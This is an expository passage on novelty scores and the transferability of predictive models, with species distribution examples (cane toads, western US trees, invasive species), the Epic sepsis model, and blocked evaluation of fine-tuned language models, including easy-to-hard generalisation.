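In *Here be dragons*, Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014) developed ExDet (short for extrapolation detection), a tool that gives separate scores for new values and new combinations of values. The first score, NT1, resembles MESS outside the reference range. For each variable, it measures how far the value lies outside the reference range, as a negative fraction of that range, or zero if the value is in range. NT1 is the sum of these numbers, whereas MESS keeps only the lowest (GRASS *r.exdet* manual). A site that is too hot by 0.2 of the range and too wet by 0.3 has an NT1 of −0.5.

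ExDet calculates the second score, NT2, only for sites where every variable is in range. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of the data while allowing for correlations. A step in a direction in which the data rarely vary counts for more than an equal step in a direction in which they often do. For two variables with correlation r, let z₁ and z₂ be the number of standard deviations by which the new site differs from the average on each. The squared distance is then

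D² = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²)/(1 − r²).

The hot, dry site from the example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, which gives D² = (1 − 1.8 + 1)/0.19, or about 1.05. The hot, wet site has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 1, which gives D² = (1 + 1.8 + 1)/0.19 = 20. The two sites have the same MESS value, but D² is 19 times as large for the hot, wet site.

Bouchet's *EXtrapolation DETection tool* turns the distance into a score by dividing the new site's D² by the largest D² in the reference set. A score above 1 means the combination is more unusual than any in the data. If the most unusual reference site has a D² of 8, the hot, dry site scores 0.13 and the hot, wet one 2.5. The program can also leave out each variable in turn to find the one that contributes most to the distance.

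Mesgaran and colleagues applied ExDet to *Acacia cyclops*, an Australian shrub introduced to many other countries. Worldwide, 10,785 points lay within the reference range on every variable, but 6,617 of them (61%) had a new combination of values. A MESS map would have shown those 6,617 points as within range.

ExDet also has a weakness, because it measures distance from the centre of the data, and there may be no data there. Suppose a survey covers 50 mountain sites between 10 and 13 °C and 50 lowland sites between 27 and 30 °C, evenly arranged around an average of 20 °C. A new site at 20 °C is at least 7 °C from every surveyed site. Half the reference sites are cooler, so MESS gives it the maximum score of 100. It also lies exactly at the centre, so its NT2 is 0, the value for the most familiar conditions possible.

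The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the data points. It would exclude the hot, wet site if no data lay in that corner, but it has the same problem elsewhere. *Everything all at once* (2025), a paper on exposure to mixtures of pollutants, points out that parts of the hull's interior may have little or no data.

Measuring the distance to the nearest training point avoids this. Shape, a metric from 2023, measures the Mahalanobis distance from the new site to the nearest training point instead of to the centre. It divides the result by the training points' average distance from their centre, so that users can compare scores across datasets. The method is flexible because users choose their own cut-off, but it does not specify what that cut-off should be.

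### The dissimilarity index

Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, also use the nearest training record and derive the cut-off from cross-validation. Their dissimilarity index takes four steps to compute.

1. Put the variables on a common scale. For each variable, subtract the training average and divide by the training standard deviation, so that a difference of 1 always means one standard deviation.
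2. Multiply each scaled variable by its importance in the model. For a random forest, they measure importance by shuffling a variable's values among the sites and recording how much the squared error increases.
3. Calculate the straight-line distance from the new site to every training site, and keep the shortest, d. Between two sites a and b, the distance is √Σ(w_j a_j − w_j b_j)², where a_j and b_j are the scaled values of variable j and w_j is its importance.
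4. Divide d by the average distance between all pairs of training sites.

An index of 0 means the new site has the same predictor values as some training site. An index above 1 means its distance to the nearest training site is greater than the average distance between training sites.

The weights matter because a model may depend heavily on some variables and hardly at all on others. Suppose temperature has an importance of 3 and rainfall 1, and the average distance between training sites is 4. One new site differs from its nearest training site by one standard deviation in temperature and two in rainfall. Its distance is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6, and dividing by 4 gives an index of 0.90. A second site differs by two standard deviations in temperature and one in rainfall, so its distance is √(6² + 1²), or about 6.1, and its index is 1.52. Without weights, both sites would be equally far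 from their nearest training sites.

Weighting can also hide differences that matter. If all the training sites have almost the same soil acidity, the model learns nothing about acidity and gives it an importance near zero. The index then barely changes for a new region with very different acidity, even if acidity determines what grows there. MESS would give that region a negative score. A modeller who uses the index should check MESS too, or set the weights from expert knowledge, which Meyer and Pebesma mention as an option.

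They tested the index on an artificial variable calculated from six climate variables for the whole of Europe, so they knew the correct value everywhere. They trained a random forest on 50 randomly chosen sites, with 19 climate variables as predictors. The index had a correlation of 0.71 with the size of the model's errors, or 0.62 without the weights. The Alps and the west coast of Norway stood out as unlike the training data.

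Meyer and Pebesma also tried a more common measure of uncertainty, the spread of the predictions from the forest's 500 trees, but its pattern did not match the pattern of the errors. This is because a decision tree divides the data at cut points such as 22 °C, so a site at 34 °C follows the same branches as an otherwise identical site at 30 °C, the hottest training temperature. Every tree therefore gives both sites the same prediction, and the spread does not grow as the temperature rises above 30 °C.

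### From the index to an area of applicability

The area of applicability is the part of the map where the cross-validated error should hold on average. To find it, a modeller needs to know how dissimilar the held-out cases were from the training data during cross-validation.

Meyer and Pebesma calculate this by giving each training site its own index. They measure the distance from the site to the nearest training site in a different fold, because the model that made the test prediction was trained without the site's own fold. These values show the distances at which the model was tested. If a new site's index is far above them, nobody has measured the model's error at that distance.

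To decide where in this list to put the threshold, they ran 972 simulations, combining 81 artificial variables with four sample sizes, from 25 to 100 sites, and repeating each combination three times. For each of several thresholds, they compared the true error within the resulting area with the cross-validated error. The two errors matched best when the threshold was the 95th percentile of the list, differing by only 0.002 on average.

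In the example with 50 sites, this put the threshold at an index of 0.59. For a variable that ranged from 0 to 1, the cross-validated RMSE was 0.08, and the true RMSE was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it. The true RMSE over the whole map was 0.10, so reporting only that figure would have mostly hidden the much larger error outside the area.

The published version of *Predicting into unknown space?* replaces the 95th percentile with the largest value in the list that is not an outlier. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimation of local training data point densities* that an outlier is any value that exceeds the 75th percentile by more than 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If those percentiles are 0.15 and 0.27, the limit is 0.27 + 1.5 × 0.12 = 0.45. A training site with an index of 0.90 is then excluded, and if the largest remaining value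 is 0.41, that becomes the threshold. Removing outliers prevents one isolated training site from enlarging the area for the whole map.

### Why a random split gives a smaller area

The same model and data can have different areas of applicability because the threshold depends on the folds. Suppose temperature is the only predictor, and six training sites form two clusters, at 10, 11 and 12 °C and at 30, 31 and 32 °C. The average distance between pairs of sites is about 12.5 degrees. With a single predictor, the scaling and weighting cancel out, so the index is the distance in degrees divided by 12.5.

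If the modeller tests one site at a time and trains on the other five, every test site has a training site 1 degree away. The threshold is then 1/12.5 = 0.08, and the area covers only temperatures within 1 degree of a training site. If the modeller instead holds out a whole cluster, the nearest training sites are 18 to 20 degrees away, and the threshold is 20/12.5 = 1.6. A new site at 20 °C is 8 degrees from its nearest training site, so its index is 8/12.5 = 0.64, which puts it outside the first area but inside the second.

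The larger area comes with a larger error estimate, because predicting from one cluster to another is harder than predicting for a neighbour. Meyer and Pebesma showed this trade-off with 500 training sites in 50 clusters of ten.

| Test | Cross-validated RMSE | True RMSE inside the resulting area | Size of the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ten-fold split | 0.021 | 0.024 | smaller |
| Whole clusters held out | 0.039 | 0.043 | considerably larger |

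Each error estimate was roughly right for its own area. The low error from the random split misleads only if someone applies it to the whole map. This partly reconciles the two sides in the dispute over blocking, because a random split of clustered data gives a fair error estimate for a small area close to the clusters, while a blocked split gives one for a larger area. Readers can't tell how accurate the predictions inside an area of applicability should be unless the report also gives the matching error and the type of split.

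A modeller can therefore also enlarge the area just by choosing bigger blocks. In the example with two clusters, the second area extends from −10 to 52 °C, although nobody has measured anything below 10 or above 32 °C. The calculation cannot show whether the species dies at 40 °C. Schumacher and colleagues recommend choosing the folds with kNNDM, which matches the geographic distances in testing to those in the intended use. This removes some of the modeller's freedom.

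### Counting similar training records

The dissimilarity index uses only the nearest training record, so a site near one isolated record can get the same value as a site near many. Schumacher and colleagues therefore add the local data density, which is the number of training records within the threshold distance of a new site. A site with a density of 0 is outside the area of applicability, and a site with a density of 1 depends on a single record that may be unusual or wrong.

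For example, a new site may lie close to one record of class 3, while several records of class 2 surround them both at a slightly greater distance. Many models would put the new site in class 3. The index would be low and raise no concern, although the surrounding records suggest class 2.

Schumacher and colleagues tested the count on another artificial variable for Europe. They drew 100 training sites, once at random and once in ten clusters of ten, trained a random forest on each set and compared its predictions with the known values in 82,405 map cells. The area of applicability covered 90.1% of the map for the random sites and 96.1% for the clustered ones. Within these areas, errors shrank as the count rose. Cross-validation had underestimated the errors in cells with few similar records and overestimated them in cells with many.

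They also used both measures to predict the error from cross-validation results alone, as a modeller without the correct answers would have to do. They sorted the held-out training sites by dissimilarity index or by density, calculated the RMSE in a small moving window, and fitted a curve in which the error could only rise with dissimilarity or fall with density. Then they compared the curve with the true RMSE. The table gives the R² of these predictions.

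| Training sites | Error predicted from the dissimilarity index | Error predicted from local data density |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Clustered | 0.40 | 0.71 |

The density predicted the error better in both cases, especially with the clustered sites. But with those sites it still greatly overestimated the error in some parts of the map.

The experiment also gives an idea of how much a small unsupported area can raise the overall error. For the random sites, the cross-validated RMSE was 0.05, and the true RMSE was 0.044 inside the area of applicability but 0.10 over the whole map. The 10% of cells outside the area must have had an RMSE of about 0.3 to raise the overall error that much. For the clustered sites, cross-validation overestimated the error inside the area of applicability, giving an RMSE of 0.11 when the true value was 0.078.

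Using real data from 703 training locations, the team mapped the number of plant species across South America. Parts of Patagonia and the Andes had a high dissimilarity index. The western Amazon had a low index but also a low density, so the predictions there are based on only a few similar records. The team expects larger errors in the Amazon than the index alone implies, but has no independent survey there to test this.

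The count uses the same threshold, so it also depends on how the modeller made the folds. With clustered data and a random split, the threshold is small and much of the map gets a density of 0. Calculating the distance from every map cell to every training record takes a long time for large datasets. The area of applicability still uses only the nearest record, though Schumacher and colleagues raise the possibility of basing it on density instead.

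### Which variables go into the score

Every novelty score depends on which variables it includes, and leaving one out can make the data's coverage look better than it is. *Everything all at once* gives an example from health research, where a hull drawn around the observed pollutant levels alone misses some gaps in the data. A mixture of pollutants may be common among adults but absent among children, so a dataset can cover the mixture but provide no evidence about its effect on children.

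Adding variables has the opposite effect, particularly for MESS. Suppose a new site has a 2% chance of being out of range on any one variable, and the variables are independent. With two variables, the chance of a negative MESS value is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. With 20 it is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, even if most of the 20 have nothing to do with the species. The importance weights in the dissimilarity index reduce this problem, but Meyer and Pebesma admit they have no formal statistical argument for the weights.

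The dissimilarity index also depends on the units of the predictors. A random forest makes the same predictions whether it receives rainfall in millimetres or as a logarithm, because the cut points move with the units, but the relative distances between sites change. In millimetres, sites with 100 and 200 mm of rain are as far apart as sites with 1,000 and 1,100 mm. On a logarithmic scale, the first pair is about seven times as far apart as the second. Two modellers with identical predictions could therefore draw different areas of applicability without either making a mistake.

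If the model relies on a variable that only happens to correlate with the answer, the index also gives that variable a high weight. In the central African forests, the predictors largely stood in for location. A distant forest could have had familiar values on all of them, and so a low index, even though the model had little basis for its prediction there. Schumacher and colleagues accept that their count has the same defect, and they recommend spatial cross-validation to help expose such variables.

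### Unsupported predictions can be right and supported ones wrong

Novelty scores can't detect concept shift, because they depend only on the predictors. If loggers clear a forest, its climate, terrain and soil type may not change. A model that uses only those variables will predict the old biomass, and the dissimilarity index will be 0. The score would change only if one of the predictors, such as a recent satellite measurement, reflected the clearing.

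Even without concept shift, good coverage does not guarantee accuracy. Silva and colleagues mapped six groups of soils in a Brazilian watershed of 1,200 hectares. MESS showed that 82.5% of the watershed was within the range of their training points, and they describe the model's output there as reliable. But in cross-validation their best model classified only 49% of the test points correctly. The terrain and satellite variables did not distinguish the soils well, so the model could misclassify a location even when its values were within the training range.

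The reference set in this study has another weakness. The team had surveyed 74 soil profiles, too few for the rarer soils, so they added 81 points whose soil they judged from satellite images. They included these points in the training data when they calculated MESS, although nobody had dug there. If some of the recorded answers are guesses, a good novelty score no longer means that a new case lies within the range of the verified data.

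A model can also be right about a new case, however far it lies from the data, if the true relation continues in the same way and the model continues it. Meyer and Pebesma show a random forest whose error does not grow in step with the index past the last training point. They still call predictions there highly uncertain, because without data nobody can tell whether the relation continues. The straight-line lizard model was right until the heat passed the species' survival limit, and nobody could have located that limit from distance alone.

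The strong correlations between novelty and error in these simulations are probably close to the best case. Both teams calculated their artificial variable from the same climate data they gave to the model, so gaps in the training data's coverage were almost the only possible source of error. In real surveys, measurement errors and missing predictors also cause mistakes, and both teams expect the correlation to be weaker there.

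A high index can show where new measurements would help. Meyer and Pebesma suggest sending surveyors to environments the training data do not cover. Before visiting any site, a team can calculate how much a planned survey would extend the area of applicability, because the index requires only predictor values and the existing model's weights.

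## Documented failures of transfer

Real species are a harder test than the artificial variables in the simulations behind the novelty scores. Ecologists have tested models for hundreds of species by fitting them in one region and comparing their predictions with records from another. This measures transferability, which is how well a model keeps its accuracy outside the places and periods that supplied its data. Most models lose accuracy, and some rank the new sites worse than chance.

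### How the cane toad models came apart

Elith and colleagues combined four modelling methods with several ways of representing the toad's absence. Some models used recorded absences, while others used background samples, which are random points that represent the available conditions. The team drew 20,000 points from all of Australia, or 10,000 from the area that toads could have reached since their release.

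For the present climate, the choice of method hardly mattered. Maps from any two methods had a correlation above 0.9 when the models used the same kind of background sample. The maps were also similar to the one from the toad's physiological model, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.86 for 23 of the 24 models. For the hotter climate, correlations with the physiological map ranged from 0.27 to 0.78.

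Elith and colleagues compared each model's cross-validated AUC with three measures of how well its future map matched the physiological one.

| Measure | A high value means | Correlation with cross-validated AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation between the maps | the maps are similar | −0.2 |
| Kulczynski's coefficient | the maps differ | 0.3 |
| AUC, with the physiological map as the answer key | the maps are similar | −0.2 |

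Models with better cross-validation scores agreed slightly less with the physiological forecast. All three correlations show this, including the positive one, because Kulczynski's coefficient measures dissimilarity. The correlations are too weak to show that a high AUC predicts worse agreement, but they provide no evidence that it predicts better agreement.

Part of this weakness may come from comparing AUC scores across models fitted to different data, which Elith and colleagues warn is not a consistent comparison. For example, a background sample from the whole continent includes deserts that are easy to tell apart from toad habitat, which raises the AUC. But among the seven models that shared the same records, weights and background area, the published scores give a correlation of only about −0.1 between AUC and similarity to the future map. Seven models is a small sample, but it shows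 no sign that mixing datasets had hidden a useful relation.

The comparator is a model rather than ground truth, although it predicts the toad's known range well. Two of the 24 models used information from it, so their agreement with it is partly due to that shared information.

Much of the disagreement about the future came from a gap in the records. The data contained no toads from the far north of the Northern Territory, a hot, humid and remote area where local knowledge suggests they do occur. The area had probably not been surveyed, but the background points covered it anyway, so it looked as if people had searched there and found no toads. With their usual settings, MaxEnt and the boosted regression trees therefore fitted a curve in which suitability falls at high temperatures. This error affects a limited part of the map in the present climate, but much more of it in the hotter climate,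 where those temperatures are far more widespread.

Forcing smoother curves removed the false decline. But a curve that never declines implies that toads can survive any heat, which Elith and colleagues call clearly implausible. They also replaced the background points with 10,000 absences from places where the physiological model predicted short or no breeding seasons. These were the first models in which the northernmost parts of Australia appeared highly suitable. Both fixes relied on knowledge of the toad's biology, since nothing in the distribution records showed that the decline was false.

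### Trees predicted from the opposite quadrant

Nobody could check the future maps for the toads against real records. In *A Test of Species Distribution Model Transferability Across Environmental and Geographic Space*, Charney, Record and colleagues (2021) set up a transfer whose predictions they could check, using 286,551 forest inventory plots from the western United States where surveyors had recorded both the presence and the absence of each tree species. For each of 108 species, they divided the map into quadrants at the median latitude and longitude of its presences, fitted models in one quadrant and tested them in the diagonally opposite one.

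The study compared 11 algorithms, including an ensemble of the others, with up to 432 transfers for each. On test plots from the training quadrant, every algorithm had an average AUC above 0.7. In the opposite quadrant, many of the models did worse than random. A generalised linear model (a regression with simple curves) beat chance most often, in 79% of transfers, compared with 69% for the ensemble and 65% for the random forest. The worst algorithm, which draws an envelope around the conditions at known presences, beat chance in 46%.

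An AUC below 0.5 means a model tends to rank the sites backwards. Suppose a tree is most common at 12 °C and becomes rarer in colder and hotter places. If the northern quadrant covers 4 to 12 °C, a model fitted there will show the tree becoming more common as the temperature rises. In a southern quadrant covering 12 to 20 °C, the tree becomes rarer as the temperature rises, so the model gives its highest scores to the sites where the tree is least likely to grow. Ecologists call this a truncated response curve, because the training data contain only one side of the peak. Charney and colleagues consider it a likely reason for the poor results, since dividing a species' range into quadrants also divides the climates it lives in.

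Most algorithms also predicted far too many presences, placing species with small ranges at most plots in the new quadrant. A map that marks nearly everything as suitable does not help someone choose land for a reserve.

The team then grouped the test plots by their distance from the centre of the training data, with up to 10,000 plots in each group. As the climate became less similar, both the AUC and the share of correct predictions fell. As geographic distance increased, the AUC fell but the share of correct predictions did not fall significantly, so dissimilarity of climate was the more consistent warning sign.

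Charney and colleagues call their test stringent and suggest that training on three quadrants and testing on the fourth might give better results. They used only climate variables and the software's default settings. A specialist who tuned each model and added soil data might do better, but most users of this software rely on the defaults, according to a review of more than 200 papers that the team cites. The typical transfer still had some predictive value, with a median AUC near 0.7 in the new quadrants for most algorithms. But roughly three in ten models did worse than random, and a conservation manager without records from the new area can't tell which ones.

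### What invasions show

When people carry a species to another continent, ecologists can fit a model to records from its native range and test it on records from the invaded range. *Species distribution models have limited spatial transferability for invasive species* (Liu, Wolter et al., 2020) compiles 65 studies that did this, covering 235 species.

The studies used different scores, so the team put them all on a scale from 0 to 10. If w is the worst possible value of a score, b the best and o the value obtained, the converted score is

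s = 10 × (o − w)/(b − w).

Scores here are AUC multiplied by 10, so random guessing scores 5. The models averaged 9.39 in the native range but 6.64 in the invaded range. In the invaded range, models for birds and mammals did best, averaging 7.33, while those for aquatic species averaged 4.79, slightly worse than random guessing.

A synthesis of this kind inherits the defects of the original studies. On every continent, people record plants and animals more often near roads and towns, so a model that has partly fitted observers' habits can appear to transfer well even if it captures little about the species. Nguyen and Leung (2022), in *How well do species distribution models predict occurrences in exotic ranges?*, tried to remove this effect. They built all their models by the same procedure and took the background sites from records of other species in the same taxonomic class. Those records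 reflect the same habits, so a model gains little by predicting where people look.

They fitted generalised additive models and MaxEnt models to the native ranges of 647 species, most of them plants, and tested them in 1,867 invaded ranges. The table gives average AUCs for both studies, with Liu and colleagues' figures converted back from their scale.

| Study and method | Native range | Invaded range |
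|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, various methods | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Nguyen and Leung, additive models | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Nguyen and Leung, MaxEnt | 0.83 | 0.69 |

The averages are close for the invaded ranges but not for the native ranges. Nguyen and Leung think their stricter data checks reduced overfitting, which would lower the native-range score and shrink the drop in the invaded range. They also suspect that Liu and colleagues' figure for the invaded ranges would have been lower if the original studies had corrected for the observers' habits.

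Just over half of Nguyen and Leung's transfers had an AUC below 0.7, a common threshold for a useful model. But results varied widely, and 25% of the additive models' transfers and 21% of MaxEnt's had an AUC above 0.8.

In both studies, models that scored higher in the native range also tended to score higher in the invaded range, but the relation was weak. In Liu and colleagues' data, a model that scored one point higher in the native range scored about a third of a point higher in the invaded range, and when the groups of organisms were taken separately, the relation was clear only for plants. These findings are compatible with the toad results because the invasion studies mostly compare different species, some of which are easier to model than others wherever they live. Elith and colleagues compared rival models of a single species, which is the choice a modeller usually faces.

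The two studies do not consistently support other rules of thumb. Models for birds and mammals transferred best in Liu and colleagues' synthesis, but Nguyen and Leung's models did worse for both groups than for plants. More records from the native range improved transfer in the synthesis, but Nguyen and Leung's additive models did slightly worse with more of them, and the researchers could not explain why. Both studies found that recent invaders were easier to predict, although modellers had expected the opposite because these species have had less time to fill their new range. Nguyen and Leung suggest that newcomers settle in the most suitable places first and spread into poorer ones later.

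### Whether novelty predicted the failures

Nguyen and Leung also tested a novelty score directly. For each invaded range, they calculated the share of sites with a negative MESS value, using the native range as the reference. This share had no significant relation to the AUC, with p-values of 0.68 for the additive models and 0.91 for MaxEnt.

They do not conclude that novelty is harmless. On average, only 11.8% of sites had negative values for the additive models and 13.4% for MaxEnt, which may have been too little variation to reveal an effect. These figures are low partly because the study included only species that had established themselves abroad and had at least 20 records there, which excluded introductions that failed because the climate was too different.

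Two features of the analysis would also make an effect of novelty hard to detect. The MESS predictor is a single number for a whole range, so it can't be used to test whether predictions were worse at the novel sites than at the familiar ones beside them. The AUC also depends on how hard the task is. Models did much worse where the species occupied a large share of the available environments, because a species that lives almost everywhere is hard to distinguish from the background. Such differences between ranges could easily hide a modest effect of novelty.

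Liu and colleagues found no clear benefit from similar environments either, but their measure was coarse. They recorded only whether the original researchers had limited the transfer to conditions found in both ranges.

Nguyen and Leung found that transfers over longer geographic distances were worse, even though most of the invaded ranges had familiar climates. Transfers to islands were worse still. The researchers infer that something they did not measure also changes with distance, such as the mix of competing species or land use.

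This seems to conflict with a 2018 review by 50 experts. *Outstanding Challenges in the Transferability of Ecological Models*, by Yates, Bouchet and colleagues, concluded that geographic distance has little to do with whether a transfer succeeds and that environmental dissimilarity matters most. It illustrates this with 20 published cases of models transferred over tens to thousands of kilometres. Nine transfers succeeded, five failed and six had mixed results, with no clear pattern by distance. The experts chose the cases for variety, so the counts can't be used to estimate how often transfer works.

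The two findings are compatible if the main obstacle differs from case to case. Charney and colleagues' opposite quadrants often differed in climate, and accuracy fell more where they differed more. Most of the invaders had reached familiar climates, so unmeasured differences could account for more of the remaining error.

In *An evaluation of transferability of ecological niche models*, Qiao, Feng and colleagues (2019) simulated 16 virtual species across Eurasia, each with a fixed range of suitable climates. They divided the continent into six regions, fitted models in some and tested them in the others. The models' scores fell as the test conditions became more novel, and none of the 11 algorithms recovered a species' full range of suitable climates from a single region. Because virtual species have no competitors, diseases or history of human disturbance, the simulations can reveal failures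 caused by data that cover too little of the climate, which a novelty score can detect, but not failures caused by unmeasured factors such as predators.

### Transfers that held up

Novel conditions do not always reduce accuracy, even in simulations. Allyn, Brodie and colleagues simulated one resident and one migratory marine species in each of two regions, off California and off the northeastern United States (*Species distribution model predictability doesn't always decline under novel temperature conditions*). They fitted boosted regression trees to data from 1985 to 2004, then predicted the species' distributions for each month from 2005 to 2020 using actual sea temperatures.

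Performance fell overall as novelty increased, and the decline began before the new conditions were clearly distinguishable from the old ones. But performance sometimes improved, when the novel temperatures were close to the species' optimum. For example, suppose a fish does best at 18 °C and the training data stop at 17 °C. A tree-based model gives 18 °C the same high score as 17 °C, which is nearly right. If the fish instead died at 18 °C, the model would be badly wrong at the same level of novelty.

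Some forecasts for real species have also succeeded. Yates and colleagues describe models that predicted the zebra mussel's arrival in the Great Lakes five years before anyone found it there. Nobody acted on the forecast, and the mussel now costs the region between $20 million and $100 million a year. Results can also vary within a narrow group. In a study of five South African dung beetles introduced to Australia, which Charney and colleagues cite, the native ranges predicted the Australian ranges well for two species but not for the other three.

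Nguyen and Leung looked for circumstances in which transfer tends to work. Models of species that had invaded North America since 1970 had an average AUC of about 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for species on Asian islands. They found these groups by searching combinations of factors in the same data, so the difference may be smaller in a new set of invasions.

### A sepsis alarm in American hospitals

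A well-known failure outside ecology involved software already in use at hundreds of hospitals. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offered a model that repeatedly scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems and reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 in its own documents.

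*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold examined, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all stays.

Epic objected that hospitals have to tune the system before using it. Moving the alert threshold changes the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but it does not affect the AUC. In 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company had begun advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first. It had adopted a more standard definition of when sepsis begins and made the scores depend less on whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics.

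An antibiotic order can predict sepsis because a doctor already suspects an infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues examined this problem in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), again with Michigan patients. Epic's model had an AUC of 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded scores from after doctors had begun to act on their suspicions, it did about as well as chance. An early warning is most useful before doctors suspect anything, and a test that includes later scores can hide a model's poor performance at that stage.

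### Four causes and what a novelty score can detect

These failures have four main causes, which often occur together.

| Cause | Example | Can a novelty score flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing variables | Invaders harder to predict far from home, despite familiar climates | No |
| Truncated response curves | Trees predicted from the opposite quadrant | Yes, where the new values fall outside the old range |
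| Changed relations | Invaders that adapt to a new climate | No, unless the predictors also combine in new ways |
| Biased sampling | Toads missing from the records of the far north | Only if the reference set leaves out places that nobody searched |

A variable missing from the model is also missing from the novelty score. Adding it to the score would reveal the difference, but a modeller who knew about the variable and had the data would probably have put it in the model already.

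Truncated curves are the most favourable case for the MESS score. For the tree that prefers 12 °C, every southern site hotter than that has a negative value. But the score does not show how far a model can safely extrapolate. Yates and colleagues report that some modellers advise extrapolating no further than one-tenth of the sampled range, but they find this rule hard to turn into practical guidance. They also say that nobody knows the minimum similarity a transfer needs.

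Relations can change because the species itself changes. Liu and colleagues note that invaders may adapt genetically to their new surroundings, or mix populations that lived apart in the native range. A similar change could affect the sepsis model, because the link between antibiotic orders and sepsis depends on how readily a hospital's doctors prescribe them.

Sometimes only the relation between the predictors changes. If rainfall and temperature together were a proxy for soil moisture in the old region, they may be a poor proxy in a region where they are correlated differently. MESS cannot detect this, but a score for new combinations of predictor values, such as the one in ExDet, often can.

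When sampling is biased, a novelty score depends on what goes into the reference set. Elith and colleagues calculated MESS from each model's training data, including the background points. Some of those points lay in the unsurveyed north, so its present climate scored as familiar. Much of the hotter future climate did score as novel, but the false decline in suitability had come from temperatures within the reference range. To expose such a gap, a modeller has to build the reference set from places that people searched and leave out randomly generated background points.

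## Blocked tests for language models

An ecologist can refit a toad model without the hottest sites and then test it on them. A developer can rarely do this with a large language model, because repeating the initial training on vast amounts of text for every fold would cost too much. The developer can usually refit only what comes afterwards, such as the fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), the worked examples in a prompt, or an automatic grader that scores the answers. A blocked test therefore mostly shows whether these additions transfer, since the underlying model may already have been trained on text about every block.

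### Choosing the blocks

The developer starts by writing down how the questions in use will differ from those with known answers.

| Use will differ in | Hold out | A test that is too easy |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whole fields | Holding out cardiology when users will ask about law |
| Difficulty | The hardest levels | Holding out final-year school problems when users will bring research problems |
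| Date | Everything after a cut-off | Holding out last week's questions when the model will stay in use for a year |
| Source of the answer | Every question graded in one way | Holding out one automatically marked exam when users will need expert judgement |

Every question then gets a label for the chosen dimension, and questions with the same label go into the same fold. Variants of the same exam problem also have to stay together, or the model will be tested on variants of problems it was trained on.

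As with kNNDM on a map, test questions should be as far from the training questions as users' questions will be. If a company replaces its model once a year, users' questions will be anywhere from a day to a year newer than the verified data, so the test questions should have the same spread of ages.

Linnenbrink and colleagues warn that using the same cross-validation to choose a model and to report its accuracy leaks information from the test into the choice. Likewise, if someone picks a prompt because it did well on the tax questions, those questions are no longer held out.

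### An invented example with five fields

Suppose a publisher has 500 graded questions, 100 from each of five fields, and fine-tunes a model on them. It wants to know how often the model will answer archaeology questions correctly, but it has no graded questions in that field. With a random five-fold split, it trains on 400 questions drawn from all five fields and tests on the other 100. With a leave-one-field-out split, it trains on four fields and tests on the fifth.

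| Field tested | Random split (% correct) | Whole field held out (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 88 | 84 |
| Geology | 80 | 70 |
| Economics | 79 | 68 |
| Medicine | 82 | 61 |
| Tax law | 81 | 52 |
| Average | 82 | 67 |

Both splits use 400 training questions each time, so the lower scores don't come from having less data. Tax law drops the most because many of its questions depend on the same few thresholds and exemptions. A random split puts some of those questions in the training set and others in the test set, so the training questions reveal answers to the test questions.

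For archaeology, 67% is a better guess than 82%, but it is still a poor one. The publisher has 500 questions but only five fields, and the accuracies of those fields have a standard deviation of 11.8 points. If accuracy varies between fields along a bell curve and archaeology is a typical field, the 95% range for its accuracy is

67 ± 2.78 × 11.8 × √(1 + 1/5), or about 67 ± 36.

The range runs from 31% to the maximum of 100%. Grading another thousand questions in the same five fields would hardly narrow it. With twenty fields and the same spread, it would shrink to about ±25 points, but it could never get much below ±23 because the fields differ.

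### Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

People are least able to check answers to the hardest questions, so difficulty is an obvious dimension to test for oversight. Researchers call a model's performance on hard questions after training only on easy ones easy-to-hard generalisation.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested it on science, maths and general-knowledge questions, mainly with the language model Llama 2. They measured accuracy on the hard questions three times: with no training examples, with easy ones and with hard ones. From these they calculated the supervision gap recovered:

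SGR = (Easy − None)/(Hard − None).

If a model gets 50% of the hard questions right with no examples, 60% with hard examples and 58% with easy ones, the SGR is 8/10, or 80%. In the researchers' experiments, the SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. As few as ten easy examples in a prompt were enough, so the researchers think the examples bring out knowledge the model already had rather than teach it new skills.

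The result is useful for deciding which training data to collect. Labels for hard questions are often wrong, and when they were wrong twice as often as labels for easy questions, training on easy questions worked better than training on hard ones once the easy error rate reached about 10%. The result is less useful for judging whether to believe an answer, since the model in the example with an SGR of 80% still gets 42% of the hard questions wrong.

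The advantage also shrank as the gap in grade level between the examples and the test questions widened. On college science and maths questions, the SGR was 74% when the examples came from eighth-grade science and 57% when they came from third grade.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, applied the idea to graders. They reasoned that checking a solution is easier than writing one, so a grader's skill might carry over to harder problems better than a solver's. They trained graders to judge the steps and final answers of solutions to competition maths problems of levels 1 to 3, then used them on levels 4 and 5. When the graders helped choose among many attempted solutions, accuracy was higher than with a majority vote, and the advantage was larger on the harder problems.

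They also used a grader to provide the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many answers and is trained to favor those that score well. Their smaller model improved from 28.8% to 34.0% on a 500-problem test, slightly better than the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on all five levels. But most of the improvement came from the easy levels, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On the hard levels it rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, or about three more problems out of roughly 260. The evidence that graders transfer therefore comes mainly from the selection experiment.

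### Ten levels instead of two

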